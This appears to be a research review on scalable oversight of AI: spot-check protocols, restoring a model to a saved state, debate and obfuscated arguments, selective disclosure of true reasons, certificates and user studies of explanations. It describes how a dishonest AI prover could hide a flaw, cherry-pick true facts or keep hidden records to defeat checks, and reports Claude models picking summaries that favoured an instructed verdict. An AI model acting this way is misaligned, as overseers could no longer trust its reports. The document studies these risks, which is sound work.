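1. The prover runs the whole procedure, lists every question and answer, and sends a short fingerprint of the list. A cryptographic hash function produces the fingerprint, so finding a second list with the same one should take an infeasible amount of computing.
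2. The prover shows, by a standard interactive protocol, that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the list leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks random positions, and the prover reveals those entries with evidence that they belong to the list.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the human judge and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Another version replaces the fingerprint with a checksum and is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Different lists can share a checksum, but nearly identical lists never do. This weaker commitment is enough because the rest of the protocol already forces the prover to stay close to a valid list, and the checksum stops it from switching between similar lists from one check to the next. Switching is a danger when later questions depend on earlier answers, for example when the first question is whether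 a clause is ambiguous and the Next, if it is, is which reading is more natural. Each layer of follow-up questions adds to the number of judgements the verifier must check. The verifier's computing time also grows with the total number of judgements, so this version takes the verifier a lot of computation.

Databases allow a different solution. The owner can extend the database to a polynomial, which has values even where the database has no entries, and the verifier then needs only one query. Chen, Kalai and Xi present this as a first step toward handling any oracle that a simple model could learn to predict.

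It is unclear how many real decisions are robust. The paper's opening example, a long legal contract, clearly isn't, since one bad passage changes the answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. But if five people judge each of 1,000 passages, a prover can hide one bad passage by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers (0.06%), and catching that 95% of the time takes almost 5,000 checks. Such redundancy protects against reviewers' occasional slips, but does little against a prover who chooses where to lie. The paper leaves open how to make the idea precise and which oversight tasks are robust. It also assumes that the verifier has a full description of the procedure, so it does not cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

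### Returning the prover to a saved state

When the prover is an AI model on the verifier's own computer, the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this ability in place of checksums and fingerprints. After the model works out its list of answers, the verifier saves its state, asks for entry 412, restores the saved state, asks for entry 80,000, and so on. The restored model has no record of the earlier questions, so its reply about one entry cannot depend on which other entries the verifier has asked about. Its replies are therefore as fixed as if it had written out the whole list in advance, and the same spot checks work.

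Soundness fails if the model can use storage that the verifier does not also restore. For example, an agent that can write files or message another system could leave itself a record of earlier questions. The saved state must also include the model's source of random numbers. A developer could meet these conditions while training its own model, but a customer who uses a model over the internet could not.

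The method uses no cryptography. Hash functions and similar tools depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard, and Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on such assumptions now that AI is putting them under more scrutiny. In October 2026, AI systems produced a machine-checked proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of a basic logic problem. Guan and colleagues also cite a paper that, assuming this result, gives a less-than-exponential-time algorithm for the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography rests. Avoiding cryptography also reduces the prover's work. In a test on an ordinary computation without an oracle, the prover ran about twice as fast as the one in a leading cryptographic proof system.

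The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six visible pixels and is right about 59% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether more than half of its guesses were a particular digit. Guan and colleagues varied the number of views from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶). The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier regardless of the number of views, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result.

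So few queries were enough because the computations were very robust. In the median computation, about 30% of the classifier's answers had to be false to produce a wrong result. By the same formula, a robustness of 5% would require 555 queries. Guan and colleagues also chose images that suited the method, taking the first 50 for which the 256-view computation accepted the right digit and was robust to at least one error in eight.

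They point out that a verifier could have estimated these majorities without any prover, by sampling about as many views as it checked. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier ones, and the experiment included neither. The experiment does show that the protocol runs and that the number of queries stays flat as the computation grows. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running them directly. The theory also does not count the work of saving and restoring a model, although the verifier restores the prover before every query, which for a large model means copying its state each time.

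### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different solution called *debate*, in which two provers argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. To check the earlier claim that the first player in a board game can force a win within 40 moves, Shamir's proof turns the game into arithmetic, while debate keeps the game and adds a second prover to play the opponent's moves. If the claim is false, a strong enough opponent can steer the game to a position that the first player hasn't won, and the judge only has to look at that final position.

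Looking at it may require human judgement, but the judge makes only one judgement, about a real position, so the problem with *x* = 10 never arises. The theorem for debate therefore relativizes, meaning that with or without an oracle, debate can settle exactly the claims that a computer can settle with modest memory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and finds that a complex task can require very few.

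Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes both models have an incentive to win, are equally able, and include one that argues for the truth. Guan and colleagues add that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, debate rewards a model for exposing its opponent's lies, so the model will learn to expose them. This gives a reason to expect a truthful debater, but only if training succeeds and the opponent can find the flaw.

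The original theorem guarantees that ability by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing power. The debaters have to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, but the judge may need to examine only one disputed step. For a large change to a program, the complete argument would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

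In *recursive* debate, the debaters go into more detail only on the part they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A reviewing model says that a function returns the wrong value. The coding model traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

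### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate fails if a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in its argument from everyone, including itself. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 91 is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says no range contains one. The opponent picks the range that contains 7 and wins. Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent knows the argument is wrong somewhere but has to guess where. With ten ranges in each round and hundreds of rounds, it will almost certainly guess wrong,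 and the dishonest debater will win.

The judge can't simply accept the complaint that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a correct argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the version of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into parts, but her opponent Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to give reasonable probabilities.

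1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into smaller ones, and a fixed rule says how their answers combine.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the smaller questions, which lets him express beliefs such as "exactly one of these claims is false".
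4. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probabilities into definite answers, and the rule combines them. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. At the last level a person answers the question, and Alice gains or loses according to how that answer compares with Bob's probability.

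Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two secret primes is itself prime. Bob runs the fast test for primality and gives her claim a probability of zero. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one range contains the smallest factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each of her ten claims a probability of 90%, which is consistent with giving her original claim zero. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

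But Bob could give the same estimates if the number were prime. Alice's ten claims would all be true, and each of Bob's probabilities would be off by only ten points, even though his overall answer would be completely wrong. An honest Alice could choose any range and show only that Bob's estimate for it was slightly off.

To protect honest provers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be *stable*. Take the correct answers to the smaller questions, and let someone introduce errors so that each answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument has stability *ρ* if, however the errors fall,

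$$P(\text{the combined result is wrong})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

An argument in which ten claims must all hold has *ρ* = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion wrong every time. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favor, must be wrong. Each favorable study then has to be wrong with probability 1/4 for the result to be wrong every time, so *ρ* = 4.

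The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round, so catching Bob in a small error late in the debate outweighs everything an honest Alice lost earlier. With *d* levels of questions, an honest Alice who can answer every smaller question earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. If she gives wrong answers, a good enough Bob can keep her average close to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Only the first guarantee depends on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using an unstable argument.

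In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclosed that their main theorem had contained an error. An earlier version defined stability by each claim's conditional probability given the answers to the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim taken alone. The change matters for Bob's estimates for the ten ranges. Given that nine of the claims are true, he is certain that the tenth is false, which is an error of 100 points if all ten are true. Taken alone, each of his probabilities is off by only ten points, and Alice's reward depends on those ten points.

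The corrected theorem shows that a good enough strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the strategy through adjustments that each require the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. The bound on Bob's computing also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split, which is about a billion for ten parts. The guarantee against dishonesty is an average over many questions, so it is suitable as a training signal but not as a verdict on any particular answer.

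*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a guarantee for every question. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts, and Alice loses at once if this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit *ρ*. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter most, and the process repeats on that part. After *d* levels, a person judges the one remaining claim. If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, whatever she does. Bob never has to know whether any part is true, so a program could play his role, which makes the debate much like a spot check.

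### Do good arguments survive small errors?

The protocols for robust decisions, prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues' protocol all make essentially the same assumption. Li and colleagues show that a single-step decision that is robust to 5% of errors has a *ρ* of at most 20. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better. If every step of an argument has sensitivity *ρ*, a reliable check takes on the order of *ρ*^*d* judgements, including any that an honest Bob requests. The table applies this to arguments with three levels.

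| How the parts combine at each level | *ρ* | Judgements in the whole argument | Judgements needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers, with 66 in favor | 3.9 | 970,299 | 59 |
| Majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favor | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| All 99 claims must hold | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |
| All 3 claims must hold | 3 | 27 | 27 |

The protocols don't reduce the work of checking an argument that depends on every one of its parts. If the argument is short, this hardly matters, since a person can check all 27 judgements. If it is long, the protocols either reject it or require about as much work as checking everything. They also reject a correct answer if Alice can't break it down into parts she knows, because she has to answer every part correctly.

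Li et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. consider it reasonable to reject delicate arguments when the parts are human judgements. If a reviewer is right 99% of the time and a conclusion depends on 100 independent judgements, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Such a conclusion would be unreliable even if everyone were honest, so rejecting it loses little.

But a sensitive argument can still be reliable. A clerk who checks 100 forms for signatures might make one mistake per 100,000 forms. The conclusion that all 100 forms have signatures is then right 99.9% of the time, yet its *ρ* is still 100, because *ρ* measures how easily a prover could hide a single lie and does not depend on the clerk's accuracy. Rejecting such an argument means losing a conclusion that is very likely right. Security reviews have the same problem, since one hole in a program can be enough for an attacker.

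Stability also offers no protection when human judges share a mistaken belief. In all these theorems the oracle is right by definition. If a prover reports the wrong answer that people would give, a verifier who checks by asking people gets the same wrong answer, and the check passes. In the MNIST experiment the classifier was wrong about 40% of the time, but the experiment used only images on which its mistakes were too scattered to outvote the right digit.

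UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions that debate needs. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses how a stronger protocol could reduce the harm from systematic errors. In a comment on that essay, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the rate of human error when many questions have no independent source of truth. Without an estimate of that rate, nobody can tell whether an argument is stable enough.

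Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most of the important problems fall into two groups. Mathematical arguments depend on every step, but a proof assistant can check them. Stable debates could handle scientific claims, which rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The long contract belongs to neither group, because the fairness of a clause is a matter of judgement and one unfair clause makes the contract unacceptable. A person therefore still has to read every passage.

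## True reasons selected to fit a decision

A person who reads an entire contract sees everything that bears on the verdict. Most justifications cover far less, and the writer chooses what to include.

Suppose a town council asks an AI system where to build a library. Ten facts are relevant, and council staff can confirm all of them from public records. The East site costs less, is closer to the station, has parking, needs no demolition and could open a year sooner. The West site is larger, closer to the schools, outside the flood zone, cheaper to heat and within walking distance of more homes. The system recommends East and gives the five facts that favor it, all of which staff confirm. If it had chosen West, it would have given the other five, and staff would have confirmed those too.

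This is the most serious objection in principle to checkable justifications. As in the argument that 91 is prime, every statement is true, and the bias comes from which ones were selected. The check on each fact is sound, but nobody has checked whether East is the better site.

The five facts should count for less the more facts the system had to choose from. Say the council starts 70% sure that the system picked the better site, and each fact independently has a 70% chance of pointing to the better site. If the council thinks the five facts are all the evidence, it will become 99% sure. If it knows that there are ten facts, and that the system shows five favorable ones whenever it can find them, it should be 94% sure. If it sees all ten and the other five favor the other site, the facts cancel out and it should stay at 70%. With thirty facts, the system could almost always find five for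 either site, so showing five should raise the council's confidence only to 71%.

### Why silence can count against a speaker

Economists have studied speakers who can hide evidence but can't falsify it, and their best-known result is optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller whose box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the box. Buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label, so the seller gains nothing by lying.

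Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers pay for 50 when it has no label. Sellers with more than 50 will then label their boxes. The unlabeled boxes now hold 25 on average, so buyers pay for 25, and sellers with more than 25 add labels too. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabeled box is empty. By the same logic, "at least six apples" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Economists call this *unraveling*. Grossman showed that it happens even when there is only one seller and buyers have no experience with the product.

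Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavorable, so the salesman cannot do better than disclosing everything. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must be able to verify not only the data but also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

An overseer can sometimes verify part of that statement for an AI system by logging every document the system opens. If the log shows that the system opened flood maps for both sites but its report doesn't mention flooding, the council should suspect that the maps favor West. But the log doesn't show what the system learned in training or which documents it avoided opening.

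Unraveling stops early when the listener doesn't know what evidence the speaker has. Suppose half of the apple sellers never counted their apples and can't prove that they didn't. Buyers can't treat an unlabeled box as empty, because many honest sellers have no count to disclose. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 41 apples can pass for them by leaving their boxes unlabeled, and buyers pay for about 41 apples per unlabeled box. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes this mimicry, and Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used it to help explain why managers keep information such as earnings forecasts to themselves. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the problem to witnesses, whose listeners are often unsure both of the facts and of how much the witness knows.

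The cost of proof has a similar effect. If proving how many apples they have costs sellers as much as ten apples are worth, those with fewer than 20 will stay silent, and buyers will pay them for ten. When proof is too expensive, Grossman's sellers can instead offer a warranty against something everyone can observe later, such as a car breaking down, and buyers have reason to distrust a seller who offers less than full coverage. A developer could offer a similar warranty on an AI system's advice, but only for decisions whose results become clear soon enough for someone to claim on it.

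The listener's attention is limited too. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the *k* most favorable. A rational buyer expects this and discounts the facts accordingly, so the buyer isn't fooled on average but still never learns the other facts. Overseers are usually in this position, because they asked for a short justification when they didn't have time to read everything.

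Real listeners are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver earned more for guessing accurately, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers, but some withheld the middle ones and earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Even people who played both roles understood the value of silence as senders but underestimated it as receivers.

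Receivers improved when they learned the true number right after every round, and senders eventually disclosed all but the worst numbers. Learning was much slower when people received only overall statistics. Overseers of AI systems seldom get either kind of feedback, because a justification that left out a decisive fact looks the same afterwards as one that didn't, unless something goes wrong.

Language models face the same problem when they judge one another's claims. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five models act as senders and receivers in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. Senders could mix checkable and uncheckable claims and leave things out. Receivers had a limited budget for checks, and senders caught in a plain falsehood were penalized. The models best at persuading were often worse at judging. Senders shifted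 between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on what receivers could verify, so better fact-checking may just lead senders to omit more. Receivers improved when they were given written advice drawn from the most successful earlier games.

### Letting the speaker choose what to show

Although selection is a problem, a listener can sometimes do better by letting the speaker choose the evidence. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire a worker only if the worker's average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but who has time to interview only one of the former employers.

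In the numerical version, each of the two jobs has a score, and the scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Hiring is right if the scores add up to at least 1, which is true for half of all candidates. The candidate knows both scores, always wants to be hired and can say anything, but the employer can check only one score.

If the employer always checks the first job and hires when its score is at least 1/2, a quarter of all decisions are wrong. A candidate with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 gets the job, and one with 0.4 and 0.9 doesn't. Now let the candidate choose which job the employer checks. If the required score is *z*, at least 1/2, the share of wrong decisions is

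$$\underbrace{(1-z)^2}_{\text{unqualified, hired}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(2z-1)^2}_{\text{qualified, rejected}}$$

At *z* = 1/2 this is still 1/4, so the choice alone doesn't help. It only changes the kind of error, since every qualified candidate now gets the job, along with half of the unqualified ones. The formula is lowest at *z* = 2/3, where it gives 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6.

| Rule | Qualified candidates hired | Unqualified candidates hired | Wrong decisions |
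|---|---|---|---|
| Employer always checks job 1, requires 1/2 | 75% | 25% | 1/4 |
| Candidate chooses the job, employer requires 1/2 | 100% | 50% | 1/4 |
| Candidate reports both scores, employer checks one at random | 100% | 50% | 1/4 |
| Candidate chooses the job, employer requires 2/3 | 89% | 22% | 1/6 |

The random check works poorly here because an unqualified candidate has to lie about only one score, and the employer misses the lie half the time.

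Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule, random or not, can bring the probability of a mistake below 1/6. Suppose a qualified candidate scores 0.6 for both jobs, an unqualified candidate scores 0.6 for job 1 and 0.27 for job 2, and a third, also unqualified, has those two scores reversed. The first candidate makes the best possible case. If the employer accepts it after checking job 1, the second candidate could have made the same case and passed the same check. If the employer accepts it after checking job 2, the third could have done so. If the employer rejects it, the first candidate is wrongly rejected. So the probabilities of a mistake about each of the three must add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein then fill part of the square of possible scores with non-overlapping trios like this one, which together force mistakes in at least 1/6 of all cases.

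In another of their examples, the best rule combines the speaker's choice of aspects with a random check by the listener. A claim is right if at least two of three aspects are good, and each aspect is equally likely to be good or bad. The speaker names two aspects as good, and the listener checks one at random. This rule is wrong in 3/16 of cases, while the best rule without randomness is wrong in 1/4.

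An overseer should therefore demand stronger evidence when the system chooses what to show, and the more reasons the system had to choose from, the stronger the evidence should be. If each candidate had held ten jobs instead of two, 98% could point to at least one score of 2/3 or more, so such a score would mean almost nothing. To set the right threshold, the employer needs to know the number of jobs and the distribution of scores, and an overseer often lacks the equivalent information about the system's reasons.

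### Certificates that cover every alternative

Selection is harmless if the justification rules out all the alternatives. Suppose a charity has four hours of a nurse's time. Each hour at a school reaches three people, each hour of home visits reaches two, and the school can host the nurse for at most three hours. With *x* hours at the school and *y* on home visits, the charity wants to maximize 3*x* + 2*y*, where

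$$x+y\le 4,\qquad x\le 3,\qquad x,y\ge 0$$

A system recommends three hours at the school and one hour of visits, which reach 11 people. To prove that no plan does better, it can tell the charity to double the first limit and add the second:

$$2(x+y)+x\le 2\times4+3\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 3x+2y\le 11$$

The certificate is the recommended plan and two multipliers, 2 and 1. It covers infinitely many alternatives, but the charity can check it with a little arithmetic.

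By contrast, a system that has already settled on two hours of each can truthfully say that this plan uses all the nurse's time, stays within the school's limit and divides the hours equally. But the plan reaches only 10 people and another reaches 11, so no multipliers can prove that 10 is the maximum. The system could give its true reasons whether or not the plan was best, but a certificate exists only for the best plan.

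Every problem of this form, called a *linear program*, has such multipliers if it has a best solution. Glazer and Rubinstein's proof uses the same principle. Their hiring rule achieves an error rate of 1/6, and their trios show that a lower rate is impossible. When a decision involves whole units, such as which of several buildings to buy, a proof may need many cases and can become very long.

The certificate covers only the alternatives, limits and goal that someone has written down. If the charity counted three people for each hour of visits and two for each hour at the school, the best plan would be four hours of visits, and its certificate would be equally valid. A system that is allowed to choose these weights can use them to rationalize a decision, just as it could by selecting facts. Somebody else therefore has to set them, and who that should be is a separate problem.

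### Criteria fixed before the decision

Most decisions have no provably best option, but an overseer can still limit the selection of reasons by fixing the criteria in advance. The council could list cost, access, size, opening date and flood risk before it asks for a recommendation, and require a finding on each for both sites. If the system then left out flood risk, the council would notice. This restores one of the conditions for unraveling, because the council now knows what evidence should exist. The same requirement would have exposed the argument that 91 is prime, because a list of the primes that might divide 91 would have included 7.

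Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, tested what happens without such a rule. Their verifier checks whether a list of mathematical terms contains everything needed to describe a simulated physical system. It receives one of twelve permitted numerical summaries of the data, some much coarser than others. The test varied only how the summary was chosen, keeping the data, the list and the verifier fixed.

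| How the summary was chosen | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Always the same fine-grained summary | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| Four summaries must agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |

The score was higher for decisive verdicts, and higher for rejecting the list than for accepting it. Choosing the summary with the highest score made the verifier wrongly reject the list in all 1,500 cases where it was complete. This was partly due to the score's design, and adjusting it afterwards cut the errors to 13 in 180 at best. On a second set of 900 cases, the fixed summary gave the right verdict every time, while the agreement rule left 255 cases undecided. Requiring agreement is therefore not always worth the undecided cases if someone can identify a good summary in advance.

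Language models made similar choices when their instructions favored one conclusion. Oikonomou and Raonic showed three Claude models the summaries together with the verdict each would produce. When asked for accuracy, the models chose summaries that led to wrong verdicts in 2 to 7 of the 180 cases where the list was complete. When asked to report missing physics, they did so in 179 or 180. Claude Opus 4.8 often chose a summary that it rated untrustworthy in separate prompts. It rated one coarse summary the least trustworthy of the twelve in 188 of 216 cases, and under the instruction to report missing physics it chose that summary in 175 of those 188.

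Fixed criteria can leave out something important. The council may learn about a buried fuel tank that nobody thought to list, and it would be absurd to ignore it. The council can add a criterion if it applies that criterion to both sites and records when and why it made the change. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives an example in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, discover that this has led to a racial imbalance, and switch to treating the poorest first. The final totals may look balanced, and each rule may be defensible, but the doctors also need to justify the switch.

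### When the checked reason was not the real one

Suppose the system's reasons for East pass every check and cover everything on the council's list, but the system chose East for some other reason. Babic and colleagues argue that this mismatch usually doesn't matter. They call the causes of a decision its *motivating* reasons and say a justification needs only *normative* reasons, which count in the decision's favor. In their view, people can trust a reliable model with a good justification even if nobody can explain how it works, much as they trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain.

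Their main analogy is an appeals court. An appellate judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favors the police too much, but reviews the reasons in the written opinion. A judge's wish to protect wetlands doesn't affect whether a law on "navigable waters" covers them. Judges also may not know their own motives, so a rule requiring them to state the true ones would often be impossible to follow.

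The US Supreme Court rejected an official's stated reason in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court held that the law allowed the question and that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support asking it. But the record also showed that he had wanted the question since the start of his term, that his staff had looked for another agency to request it, and that he had contacted the attorney general himself. By five votes to four, the Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The government later dropped the question.

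The majority accepted that officials often have unstated motives and that these alone don't make a decision unlawful. It objected because the stated reason had so little to do with the decision, and the duty to give reasons exists so that courts and the public can examine genuine reasons. Justice Thomas, joined by two other justices, wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

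One argument for the majority's view is that people who challenge a decision by answering its stated reasons are wasting their time if the decision never depended on them. Showing that the Justice Department didn't need the data should have changed Ross's mind if he had really acted on the department's request, but if the request was a pretext, he could have looked for another reason.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for an appellate judge who learns that the trial judge took a bribe. Even though a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion, the bribe probably matters because no reviewer can check everything. A trial judge decides which witnesses to believe and which facts to stress, and a bribe is evidence about how the judge made those choices. The real motive matters more when the overseer can check less of the decision. The charity doesn't need to ask about bribes because its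 certificate leaves nothing unchecked. A complete proof also leaves nothing unchecked, even if one model writes it after another has already chosen the answer.

Motives also matter for decisions that nobody has checked yet. Babic and colleagues imagine an organ-allocation algorithm that is fair and transparent except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. If the algorithm gave only medical reasons, it could probably find true ones for turning down almost any of these drivers, and a reviewer who read one case at a time might never notice. Comparing the drivers with medically similar patients across thousands of cases would reveal the pattern without anyone looking inside the algorithm.

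## Experiments on people and models who read justifications

A reviewer who sees one decision at a time often has only the stated reasons to judge it by. Researchers have tested many people in this position and have usually found that reasons make them more willing to agree with a system but no better at noticing when it is wrong.

Fok and Weld proposed in 2023 that an AI system's explanations help people when they let them check its answer. They collected 29 comparisons from earlier experiments in which an AI system advised a person and explained its advice, and looked at when the two together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, they did not. In three, they did, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the advice and a confidence score. In the other five, the pair did better and the explanation let the person check the answer, as a path through a maze does, or a Wikipedia passage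 containing the fact in question.

Explanations that look alike can differ in whether they help a reader check the answer. A system that calls a film review positive might highlight the sentences praising the special effects, but the review may go on to call the film terrible, so even accurate highlights don't show whether the system is right. Fok and Weld also imagined a system that has to name the nearest of three exits from a maze. They conjectured that a path to the recommended exit would not help anyone decide whether to accept the answer, whereas the shortest paths to all three would.

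Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed checking, so their table suggests the idea but doesn't test it. Later experiments are a fairer test.

### With and without something to check

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used questions that no explanation could settle. They asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the rest read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

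The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw predictions alone, and in an exploratory analysis this was true of both right and wrong predictions. Reliance on the predictions tapered off in the extreme condition, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off. The researchers had expected it to keep rising with persuasiveness.

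In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims each from fact-checking websites, along with a model's verdict on each claim and its stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and they could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group also read reasons for the verdict that quoted or summarized the documents, another read reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third read no reasons.

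| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so explanations that quoted evidence did not measurably increase overreliance here, although explanations had in many earlier studies. This fits Fok and Weld's idea only loosely. Every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show that the documents were the reason for this result. Each group also made only about 280 decisions about wrong verdicts, too few to rule out a real increase of several percentage points.

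As the last row shows, readers who got reasons checked less, presumably because the reasons seemed sufficient. Participants who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. Even so, 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than the 10–28% who had followed links in earlier studies. Putting the evidence one click away, inside the same window, may matter more than how the system words its explanation.

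### A score for justifications

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether justifications help, because a reader can score well by agreeing with a system that is usually right. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a score called *balanced verifiability* that corrects for this. It starts from a judgement of each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly. The score for each group is the share of its answers that a reader judges correctly with the justification, and the overall score is the plain average:

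$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\left(v_{\text{wrong, missed}}+v_{\text{wrong, caught}}+v_{\text{right, doubted}}+v_{\text{right, accepted}}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the reader's judgements come out like this:

| Answer | Verdict without justification | Answers | Judged correctly with justification | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
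| Wrong | Rejects it | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Right | Rejects it | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Right | Accepts it | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |

The justifications raise the reader's accuracy from 82% to 90%, but all of the gain comes from accepting right answers that the reader had doubted. The reader now catches 11 of the 20 wrong answers, down from 12. Balanced verifiability is 0.725. A reader who accepts everything, ignores the justifications or tosses a coin would score 0.5.

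Zhu and colleagues tested this on 19 undergraduates, using 40 competition mathematics problems with ten in each group. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without and 80.9% with. The difference is four judgements out of 152, so the result shows little more than that the justifications were not much use to students who could already judge the answers well.

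Weaker readers gained more from seeing justifications. Three language models went from 55.0% to 84.8% correct when they had to judge without reasoning first, and from 85.0% to 90.8% when they could reason. The models agreed moderately well with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues used models as the readers in the rest of their experiments.

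Those experiments included tests of the model Tulu 3.1 8B on grade-school word problems before and after *preference training*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better-liked and less-liked answers.

| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missed without justification | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong, caught without justification | 0.872 | 0.824 |
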